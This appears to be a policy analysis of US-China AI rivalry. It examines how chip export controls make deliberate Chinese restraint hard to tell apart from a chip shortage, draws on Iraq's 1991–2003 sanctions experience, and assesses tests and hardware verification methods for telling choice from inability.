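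Honest states are also less willing to attempt reassurance because it weakens them. Limiting its own power leaves a country weaker against everyone, including third parties, whereas publicly threatening war takes nothing from a country that means it. A Chinese government that sincerely feared AI would still have to consider India, Japan and its own economy before slowing down. It might settle for a small gesture, which a government racing to develop AI could easily copy.

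### Who gains by misstating the shortage

An American analyst needs to know roughly how much spare compute China has, but the people who know most about it have reasons to overstate or understate the amount.

| Who | Reasons to call the shortage severe | Reasons to call it mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Supports its complaint that Washington is holding China back | Makes China look strong and the controls look futile |
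| Chinese laboratories | Excuses late products | Reassures investors and hides smuggled chips |
| Chip sellers | Few | Controls that barely slow China are hard to justify |
| American advocates of controls | Suggests that the policy works | Justifies closing the remaining gaps |

DeepSeek's chip supply came under public scrutiny in early 2025, after its R1 model drew worldwide attention. Amodei told Schneider that the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, but that DeepSeek had not confirmed any figure. The estimate included about 10,000 H100s, which Amodei thought DeepSeek must have smuggled or bought through a shell company. A company that obtained chips in either way has good reason not to publish an inventory.

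The most direct way for a Chinese government to prove its restraint would be to show that it had usable chips standing idle. But American officials might well conclude that the controls were too loose, and could tighten them. If some of the chips were smuggled, China would also be handing over evidence of a crime. A China that was racing would have the same reasons to keep quiet about its chips, so silence is compatible with either restraint or racing.

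Nvidia argues that the fewer chips it sells to China, the more customers Huawei will have. Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Nvidia may be right about Huawei, but it would have made the argument either way because it wants the sales.

Advocates of controls can also interpret almost any Chinese result as support for their case. Amodei said DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". He argued that the cost of a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, that DeepSeek had roughly followed that trend, and that its next steps would depend on getting far more chips. Chinese executives' later complaints about compute support his argument. But someone who treats a strong Chinese model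 as a reason for tighter controls, and a weak one as proof that the controls work, will favor controls whatever China does.

Critics of the controls, by contrast, tend to play down their effects. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's success as a sign that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits "rather than being inhibited by them", but acknowledges a few lines later that controls do limit their compute. An analyst can partly correct for bias on both sides by giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. If Nvidia said that the controls were slowing China badly, that would be stronger evidence than the same claim from someone who had helped to write them.

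### Controls that stay whatever China does

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out a new aim for export controls. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but he wanted it to keep as large a lead as possible. That aim has no stopping point, so nothing China did to show caution would count toward ending the controls.

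A little algebra shows why this matters. Let V be the value to China of relief from the controls, and k the cost of restraint. Let r be the probability of relief if China shows restraint, and p the probability if it does not. As a way of getting relief, restraint is worthwhile only if:

(r − p) × V > k

Suppose relief from export controls is worth 100 units to China, and China loses 10 units by showing restraint. Restraint is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of relief by more than 10 percentage points. Tighter controls make relief more valuable, so a smaller rise would be enough. But if Washington is equally likely to grant relief whether or not China shows restraint, then restraint gains China nothing from Washington, however painful the controls are.

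The United States has loosened its export controls at times since 2022, but without making r noticeably larger than p. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 chip sales in 2025 to rare earth magnets, and Washington later approved sales of the H200. Neither decision depended on how carefully China was developing AI. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that leverage over the supply of magnets does more to loosen controls than caution in AI development.

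Yoder recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat such as "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if it also conveys that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give way. The political scientist Reid Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the difficulty of making the promise not to punish those who comply believable.

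Some reasons for restraint would remain under unconditional controls. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of their own models, slowing down would benefit them even if Washington never noticed. The controls mainly discourage restraint meant to reassure, and tacit restraint depends on that motive. Any restraint that continued would at least be harder to dismiss as an attempt to get chips.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

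Iraq gave up its most dangerous weapons under sanctions but failed to convince others that it had. The reasons are unusually well documented because the American-led invasion of 2003 gave researchers access to the regime's records, including tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in Resolution 687 to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, and tied relief from severe sanctions to cooperation with inspectors. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, explained in a lecture at Oxford that relief would not be automatic. The Security Council would decide whether Iraq had done enough, and several of its members had just fought Iraq.

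Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to tell the inspectors everything because they did not think they could hide programs with thousands of employees. But Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, decided that Iraq should declare only what outsiders already knew. The regime also destroyed chemical and biological weapons without UN supervision, which left it with no good way to prove they were gone. Saddam later told his American interrogators that this had been a mistake.

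Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a site they were trying to search. By late 1991, the inspectors and the main governments on the Security Council believed that Iraq would cheat until someone caught it. As Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes in *Cheater's Dilemma*, this left Iraq unlikely to get relief from sanctions whether it disclosed more or continued its denials.

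Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on the governments applying the pressure. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given the Americans everything and got nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". Pauly judged how credible the threats and assurances were in each period and compared that credibility with what Iraq conceded.

| Period | Did Iraq make concessions? | Credibility of the threat | Credibility of the assurance |
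|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes | High | High |
| 1991–93 | Yes | High | Medium |
| 1994 | No | High | Low |
| 1995 | Yes | High | Medium |
| 1996–98 | No | High | Low |
| 2002 | Yes | Higher | Low |
| 2003 | No | Higher | Lower |

The threat was credible throughout, so it cannot explain why Iraq conceded in some years and not others. Until 2002 Iraq made concessions only when it had some hope of sanctions relief. By 1998 the Clinton administration had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power, and Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors.

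The theory fits 2002 less well, because Iraq readmitted inspectors when it had little hope of relief. The threat had grown, and Iraq no longer had a weapons program to give up, so it had less to lose by letting them in. The ratings are also one scholar's judgments about a handful of periods, but they are evidence against the common view that tougher sanctions would have been enough.

By 2002 Saddam wanted to cooperate fully, but he could not get his government to do it. According to Braut-Hegghammer's lecture, ministers spent hours pleading with officials to believe the order was genuine. Some officials had hidden documents and equipment designs, in a few cases in their gardens, because they hoped to sell them or expected the regime to fall. Even some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons.

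The Duelfer report (2004) came from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. According to PBS (2004), it found that Saddam "chose" not to have such weapons in militarily significant amounts between the 1991 and 2003 wars. But he did not mean this to last. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the report on his aims, concludes that he wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons later.

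If the report is right, Saddam behaved much like the hostile state in Yoder's model, which cooperates until the pressure lifts. American officials were wrong about the weapons he had in 2003, but they had reason to worry about what he would do without sanctions. Lifting sanctions would have made sense only with long-term monitoring, which Iraq had accepted in principle.

Pauly thinks Iraqi officials under Saddam were evasive because they feared that each admission would bring more punishment. He found no new evidence for the explanation many people gave after 2003, that Saddam was bluffing to frighten Iran, Israel or his enemies at home. A Chinese company with smuggled chips might also fear that admitting to them would bring more punishment.

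### Where the comparison fails

Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons, which is hard because an inspector who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. China would have to prove that it has chips it is not using. That should be easier, since an inspector can see a working chip, but only if China is willing to show it.

Resolution 687 gave Iraq a list of demands. The chip rules do not require China to slow AI development, so China has even less reason than Iraq had in 1991 to expect a reward for doing so. But Chinese laboratories have not spent years falsely claiming to have slowed down, so a first claim of restraint would meet less distrust on that point.

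China is also in a much stronger position than Iraq was. Iraq was a defeated country with a ruined economy, and it faced invasion if it refused. China makes some of its own chips, controls minerals that American industry needs, and has nuclear weapons. The controls hurt China much less than the sanctions hurt Iraq, and China can get some of them lifted without making concessions on AI.

Iraq's difficulty controlling its own officials may apply better to China. Saddam was a dictator, yet he could not make frightened officials hand over documents. Beijing would have to restrain competing companies, some of which need new models to survive. If one company kept training in secret and American intelligence found out, Washington would probably see the whole policy as a deception.

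### American signals from behind the controls

By lengthening the lead of the country that imposes them, controls make that country more likely to slow down but also make its restraint less convincing. Amodei told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on making its AI safe. It would still be 18 months ahead. An American government that cared only about dominance could accept the same delay, so Beijing would learn little from it. If the lead were only six months, the delay would use it up. A government bent on dominance would be unlikely to accept that, so Beijing would learn more from the delay.

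Controls also leave Beijing unsure what Washington wants. Yoder notes that China could be pressing its claims in the South China Sea for natural resources, national identity, military power or control of trade routes, and that these motives would worry Washington to very different degrees. Washington could likewise intend a chip rule to weaken the Chinese military, protect American companies or buy time for safety work. American officials have cited both military and commercial aims at various times, and Chinese officials can believe whichever alarms them most. When the same people ask for slower AI and tighter controls, as Amodei did in September, the request for controls affects how Chinese officials interpret the request for slower AI.

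Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related promise that the United States could make. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten the survival of rival countries, even with AI powerful enough to do so easily. They consider how the United States would use such AI and leave out proposals to develop it more slowly.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a credible American promise. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after AI has made the United States much stronger, when penalties that look large today may seem trivial. The second, the type-shift problem, is that leaders change, and the same leader may want different things once dominance is within reach. Even accurate knowledge of American intentions today could therefore mislead a rival. The United States also could not rely on voters to enforce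 the promise, because they might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if America gained. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest need no technical breakthrough. The United States could make public commitments, instruct its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and change the rules on how officials use them. More ambitious steps, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. They think a credible promise is hardest to make if the United States is certain to be the only country with AI powerful enough to do this. If rivals doubt that it will be the only one, or that the AI will be so powerful, modest reassurance might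 be enough to keep them from starting a war to stop the United States from getting it.

Chip controls make the hardest case more likely, since their purpose is to keep America ahead. A believable American promise not to use powerful AI against China could offset some of this by giving China less reason to race. But the promise would not help China tell a deliberate American slowdown from a commercial one.

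The same paper cites research on how Chinese military analysts viewed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's. If Chinese officials still think this way, a promise from the US government would have to cover what American companies build.

### The case for controls

Advocates of export controls can reply that without controls there might be no American slowdown for Beijing to misread. Amodei told Schneider that if the two countries were evenly matched, each would have good reason to keep advancing because of AI's economic and military value. He called the argument that China would overtake an America that slowed down alone "absolutely correct".

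Amodei's core argument is that the United States can stay ahead either by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding China back, which doesn't. This is a serious argument for anyone who wants slower AI. A single law could make all American companies slow down together, but no law binds both America and China. Amodei thought cooperation with Beijing was worth attempting but would achieve little without compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone. He also admitted that his own plan might be futile.

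Controls may also give Washington leverage. China would have little reason to accept limits on both sides if it expected to win a race, but it could gain from them if it was falling behind. On this view, America should lift its controls only as part of an agreement, just as countries disarm under a treaty and not before it. Most of the diplomatic damage from the controls has already been done, and lifting them unilaterally would not undo all of it.

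Opponents answer that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that the two countries lack trust. Lifting some controls might restore part of it, even if China remembered why the United States had imposed them. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration appears to have offered to trade the controls for slower AI development.

Chatham House gives other reasons to doubt that the controls give Washington leverage. Smugglers get around them, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so relief is worth less to China. American policy has also been erratic. Trump loosened several controls while Congress tried to tighten them, and in April 2026 a House committee advanced a set of export control bills. If Congress writes controls into law, a president may no longer be able to promise Beijing that they will end.

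The arguments from breathing room and leverage also call for different policies. Washington has to keep the controls to give American companies time to slow down safely, but it has to be willing to lift them if it wants to use them as leverage. It could do both in sequence by keeping its lead until China accepted limits that inspectors could check, and then relying on those limits instead. China would have to know the terms, however, and Washington has not stated any, so the controls currently offer breathing room but very little leverage.

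### How large a lead is enough

The breathing-room argument assumes that the lead will eventually be large enough to allow a slowdown. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts that it ever will be. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could be comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how large. Amodei's September essay gives no figure either. He writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which is close to what Sullivan had said four years earlier.

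Her objection can be put as a subtraction:

time available for slowing down = lead − margin that officials want to keep

Suppose the lead is eight months and officials want a margin of six, so they can accept a delay of two months. If controls then lengthen the lead to twelve months, officials could accept a delay of six, but only if the margin they want stays the same. If they now want a margin of ten months, they can still accept a delay of only two.

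Qian thinks the margin keeps growing because it is based more on anxiety than on measurement. Evaluators have consistently found Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep describing China as about to catch up. They often cite advantages that matter little at the frontier, such as researchers returning home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

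A cautious official could defend increasing the required lead over time. Estimates of how far China lags vary by several months, and if AI systems are speeding up their own development, a country could lose a lead of a given length faster than before. These are reasons to want a larger margin, but they don't justify leaving its size undefined, because no lead can satisfy a requirement that has no number.

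Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the strongest form of Qian's claim. In Amodei's example from 2025, the United States would spend a quarter of its lead on safety. Most evaluators put the Chinese lag at four to eight months, so a quarter of it is one to two months. Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, which is within this range. At least one company has therefore slowed down without waiting for a larger lead. However, it is still asking for tighter controls, and the US government has not followed its example.

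A published margin would also help Beijing interpret American behavior. If Washington announced that it would slow down whenever its lead passed nine months, and then did so, Chinese analysts could check the slowdown against the rule instead of guessing at motives. But China would also learn from the rule how far behind it had to stay for America to be careful, and no Chinese government is likely to accept that openly.

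## Observations that could separate choice from inability

A country that holds back should behave differently from one that has run out of chips, even if both release new models at the same rate. An analyst could check how much compute the country leaves unused, which kinds of work it slows, and how it reacts when its limits change. The analyst could also check whether its best-supplied companies slow down as much as the rest, and what it allows outsiders to verify. Chip controls make all five tests less reliable, but they affect the test of outside verification least.

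### Unused capacity

A country that is racing with too few chips should use nearly all of them, while a country that is restraining itself should leave usable compute idle or keep it off large training runs. Idle chips are the clearer sign but probably the rarer one, because a laboratory that trained less would normally use the spare chips to serve customers. A laboratory short of chips also uses most of its compute to serve customers, as Alibaba's Qwen team did, so the analyst has to compare the size of a country's largest training run with the largest its chips would allow. Developers seldom publish either figure.

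Outsiders can count chips only roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, almost as many as Epoch AI attributed to China.

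A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. It takes ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China and splits it using the Institute for Progress's shares for smuggled and rented chips. The range for smuggled chips is proportionally as wide as Epoch AI's. The high figure for rented compute follows King's calculation, and the low one is simply half the middle figure. The calculation also assumes that Chinese laboratories leave a fifth of their compute unused, and that an analyst knows exactly how much they use, 2.24 million H100-equivalents.

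| Millions of H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported legally or made in China | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Smuggled | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| Rented abroad | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Total capacity | 2.14 | 2.80 | 4.16 |
| Share that seems unused | None | 20% | 46% |

The analyst would conclude from the low estimates that China was using every chip it had, while nearly half its compute would seem to be unused if the high estimates were right. The two estimates are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction, but even if their errors are independent, the unused share could be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percent. Leaving a fifth of China's compute unused would be a large sacrifice, but that amount is no bigger than the middle estimate for smuggled chips alone.

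According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such sites need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Even for large sites, satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Electricity use gives a rough idea of activity, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

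Even idle chips may have nothing to do with safety, as with the H200s that Beijing has kept waiting in Hong Kong.

### Selectivity

Deliberate restraint should mainly affect dangerous work, such as using AI to automate AI research or training models to hack, while a compute shortage should affect all work that needs a lot of compute, dangerous or not.

Much of the most dangerous work also needs a lot of compute. If a Chinese laboratory abandoned a plan to run thousands of AI agents as researchers, either caution or a lack of chips could explain it. An analyst would learn more from dangerous work that needs little compute, or harmless work that needs a lot.

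| Kind of work | Example | Under a shortage | Under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and expensive | Running thousands of AI agents as researchers | Slows | Slows |
| Dangerous and cheap | Publishing the weights of a finished model that can hack | Continues | Slows |
| Harmless and expensive | Generating video for customers | Slows | Continues |
| Harmless and cheap | Training a small translation model | Continues | Continues |

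Continued work on harmless projects that need a lot of compute is imperfect evidence of restraint, because a company that slows down for commercial reasons also protects its paying services. Better evidence would come from dangerous work that needs little compute, such as publishing the weights of strong models, which Chinese laboratories have so far continued to do.

Test scores give mixed evidence. GLM-5.2 trails American models by less in hacking than overall, the opposite of what selective caution would produce. Kimi K3 was very good at programming and much weaker at hacking, which fits caution better. That gap also fits a limit on distillation, since Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public. A laboratory can also lag in one skill just because it worked on others.

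Whether a company stops only some of its work is more useful evidence for judging American companies, which have the resources for most kinds of work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models in September but kept serving customers. A general shortage of chips would not produce that pattern, but a wish to protect revenue while fixing a security flaw would.

### Response to changed limits

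If a limit is binding, the actor should speed up when the limit loosens and slow down when it tightens. In the earlier capacity model, suppose looser controls raise China's capacity from 75 to 120. A racing China would increase its output from 75 to 100, while a restrained one would stay at 60.

Tightening export controls can distinguish restraint from inability only while China's capacity stays above the output a restrained China would choose. If capacity fell from 120 to 75, for example, China would have to cut its output if it were racing but not if it were restrained. If capacity fell to 50, it would have to cut its output in either case.

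The test also requires the country to accept the chips. When Washington approved the H200, Beijing blocked most imports, so Chinese capacity hardly rose at first. Output would have stayed flat whether the laboratories were racing or holding back, and an analyst who assumed the chips had arrived could have wrongly concluded that the laboratories were holding back.

American officials may be making a similar mistake about demand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s in January, before Beijing intervened, so the later lack of orders is poor evidence of how much compute the laboratories want.

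The November 19 rule on rented compute tests the opposite change, although its effect on new models will take months to appear. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train models that someone else supplies to Chinese companies, which closes one way around it. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company might move that work abroad and free chips at home for training, so its training capacity could fall by less than the rented compute it lost.

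Tighter controls may at least produce better data. National Law Review says that chip exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centers check who owns their customers, and to treat a data center's refusal to answer as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such records could narrow the range for rented compute in the table above. But companies and governments will hold most of them, and customers with something to hide may use middlemen.

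### Firms with and without stockpiles

A chip shortage should slow companies with few chips first, while a national policy of restraint should also slow companies with plenty. Comparing the two groups can remove causes that affect both. Suppose every Chinese company released a major model every six months before the November rule, and afterward companies with few chips take ten months and well-supplied ones take seven. The shortage probably explains the three-month difference. Something else added a month for everyone, perhaps an order from Beijing or American defenses against distillation.

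Analysts can already roughly compare companies that seem to have chip stockpiles, such as Tencent, with those that have fewer chips, such as Moonshot. But nobody outside the companies knows how large the stockpiles are, and a company that expects years of controls may ration its chips instead of using them. A delay at Tencent could therefore still be due to a shortage.

A cautious Chinese policy might also slow the same companies that a chip shortage would. Moonshot and Z.ai have made some of China's most capable models with relatively few chips. If Beijing told only the developers of the most capable models to wait, those two would be among the first to stop, while companies with more chips might continue, which is the pattern an analyst would expect from a shortage.

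The comparison works better for restraint by a single company. If one well-supplied laboratory stops a kind of training that similar laboratories continue, a national shortage cannot be the reason, but the laboratory might have stopped because of its own technical or financial trouble.

### Disclosure and verification

The other tests rely on things a government or company would do anyway. Disclosure is intended to communicate, so an analyst does not have to guess what it means but still has to determine whether it is true.

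The simplest evidence of choice is when a laboratory announces in advance what it will stop, for how long, why, and what would make it start again. This is more informative than an excuse after a missed deadline, because outsiders can compare later events with the plan. But a laboratory that already expected a delay could announce it early and call it caution, so someone with inside access needs to corroborate the explanation.

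Outside evaluators can now help distinguish choice from inability. If they had the same kind of access as employees, they could see whether a training run had stopped, whether the chips still worked, and what managers had written about the reasons for stopping. The main problem is whom the evaluators answer to, since neither government would readily trust an evaluator chosen by the other.

Governments could rely less on such trust if they could check the hardware. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared compute did what its owner claims and that there is no significant undeclared compute, in known or hidden data centers. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties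 such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence.

Compute accounting bears most directly on unused capacity. Suppose a data center with 10,000 chips reports on 90 days of work, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Its operator declares that 20 million went to serving customers and running small experiments. A verifier then repeats a sample of the declared jobs to check that they are real and took about as long as claimed, because an operator could hide training by exaggerating the time other work took. If the declarations prove accurate, only 1.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, so a training run that needed 10 million could not have taken place there.

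Repeating the jobs could expose the operator's code and models, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing it in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". They consider it more promising for inspectors to leave the fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but allow only slow connections to the outside. The group could still answer customers in text, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a model with them efficiently.

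In a chip location check, a chip sends signed replies to servers in known places, and the servers measure how long each reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers. Anyone who extracted the secret signing key from the chip could fake its location. Such checks could help the US government find smuggled chips and estimate China's capacity, but they would not show whether a chip was training a model or switched off.

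Sensors might show what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power and network use when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Researchers are moving toward that test. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips that include training hidden inside work declared as customer service. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving a cluster for later checks, but does not address undeclared compute.

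| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance explanation | The stated reason, length and end of a slowdown | Ready, but easy to misuse |
| Outside evaluators | Whether work stopped, and internal reasons | Ready where both sides trust them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret orders, hidden sites, false declarations | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unknown |
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Ready if the owner gives access |
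| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs stronger chip security |
| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are training | Works with cooperation, unproven against evasion |
| Compute accounting | How much chip time went to training | Needs trusted sites and more research |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | Years away |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones most useful for checking a treaty were the least developed. Meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research is much further along. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology.

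Most of this research concerns treaties, where a verifier has to make sure that a country does not exceed a limit. Recognizing restraint requires evidence that the country could have exceeded the limit, which a verifier can get without a complete inventory of chips. If inspectors saw 200,000 usable chips standing idle for three months, they would know that China had at least that many to spare, however many others it had.

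Inspectors would still have to rule out a large training run elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceivably hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the same range for the number of chips it may take to train a frontier model, so a hidden site could be large enough to train one. Barnett also warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may refuse to open military data centers.

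Switching chips off under inspection would be the least technical proof of restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this whenever verifiers cannot be sure how chips are being used. Shutting them down would be very expensive, because they could not serve customers either, but the expense would help make the proof convincing. If China feared tighter export controls, it would still hesitate to show American inspectors its spare chips.

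Controls could nevertheless make an agreement easier to verify. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an illustrative model that assumes a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from racing in secret would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On these assumptions, controls that keep China short of compute would give Washington more time to respond to cheating. But that advantage shrinks as both countries add chips during a pause. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring takes half the resources. The model counts only these resources, not the risk that monitoring reveals military or commercial secrets.

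### Whether disclosed restraint is still tacit

Tacit restraint involves no agreement, but it can be public. A government can publish its laboratories' compute use and explain why they have slowed down without promising its rival anything, so it remains free to change course. The Soviet Union likewise announced its 1956 troop cuts.

Inspection by a rival country is harder to classify, because the two governments have to agree on visas, sites and rules about what inspectors may copy, even if neither has agreed to slow down. Such an arrangement would combine tacit restraint with explicit verification. The restraint is no longer tacit once each side makes its slowdown conditional on the other's under stated terms.

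A skeptic could object that publishing compute records keeps the term "tacit restraint" but gives up most of what made such restraint attractive. Governments may prefer tacit restraint because it needs no negotiation, exposes no secrets and lets leaders avoid admitting at home that they slowed down for a rival's benefit. Publishing the records would sacrifice the last two advantages. Barnett goes further, arguing that lasting restraint of almost any kind implies international verification, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

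The objection is strong for a slowdown that lasts years. If the slowdown lasts only a few months, limited disclosure may be enough, since the rival's first response can be small and easy to reverse. A government could start by explaining its restraint publicly and bringing in an outside evaluator, and negotiate inspections only if its rival responded. It could also slow down without saying so, but a Chinese government that did this while chip controls were in force would have to expect Washington to attribute the slowdown to a lack of chips.

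### The dialogue, the incident channel and Shenzhen

The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 is a first step toward a way for the United States and China to explain decisions to restrain AI to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Trump administration writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions slowing down.

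Bessent later described a somewhat wider agenda in which he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help observers tell whether a delay was a choice or the result of inability. If a Chinese laboratory delayed a model because it had failed a test that American experts also used, those experts would have some idea of what the result meant.

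The incident channel could carry an explanation quickly, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not said which incidents qualify or what notice they would give. They could agree to use the channel for training pauses as well. A short message when a laboratory stopped training, and another when it resumed, would have spared Beijing three weeks of uncertainty in October, when OpenAI was training again but had not announced it. The messages might be false, but a false message on an official channel would have more serious diplomatic consequences than a vague remark to investors.

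On November 19, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen about military AI. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (relayed by Rediff, 2026). It is hard to hold China to the agreement when only the US has described it in detail.

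Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. But Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from the race for better AI, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". The understanding limits how the two countries may use AI, but not how fast they may develop it.

### Limits on use and limits on pace

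Chip controls could readily explain slow Chinese progress in AI, but not why a Chinese commander would wait for a person to approve an attack, since human approval requires no extra chips. If China kept humans in charge when it had AI able to act alone, Washington could not credit the export controls for that choice.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The restriction would also reduce that advantage, because the military would have to wait for a person. Inability is still a possible explanation, since a military may keep people in charge only because its AI is unreliable. That explanation should become less plausible as the systems improve.

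Limits on use are harder to observe. Outsiders can see when a laboratory releases a model, but they cannot watch officers in a command center decide whether to fire. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is only formally involved in the decision. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine without clear limits on which decisions humans must make. A country could also drop a limit on use in minutes, while a laboratory that had slowed its training might need months to catch up.

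American behavior raises the same doubt. Frudd notes that in September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. The command could keep humans in charge of major operations, but a Chinese official would have to take that on trust.

A limit on use is easier to believe than a limit on pace if both sides can see that it is being kept, and harder to believe otherwise. Keeping one promise might also make later ones easier to believe, as Patell and Guest cite research which found that a reputation for restraint makes a country's reassurances more credible. The Shenzhen understanding could build such a reputation only if the two militaries described their approval procedures or allowed each other to observe exercises.

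A developer that refused to publish the weights of a finished model, or to let it work on its own successor, would be restricting the use of something it already had. A lack of chips would not explain withholding the weights, and would only partly explain keeping the model from working on its successor. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published weights, and evaluators could check how it uses a model internally. Under the export controls, the clearest sign of restraint from China would probably be a laboratory withholding a dangerous finished model and giving the danger as its reason.

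### Two slowdowns of 2026

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 and Anthropic's postponement of its next flagship happened within weeks of each other, so they make a useful comparison.

| Test | Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Anthropic's next flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | No inventory, and no sign of spare chips | No figures on how it is using the chips |
| Selectivity | Largest model delayed, smaller one released | Pretraining and releases delayed, smaller projects continue |
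| Changed limits | Delay began before the November rule could have much effect | No known change in outside limits |
| Other firms | Some well-supplied firms also expected delays | OpenAI had resumed training in October |
| Disclosure | Anonymous source blamed distillation defenses | Public reason and a minimum length |

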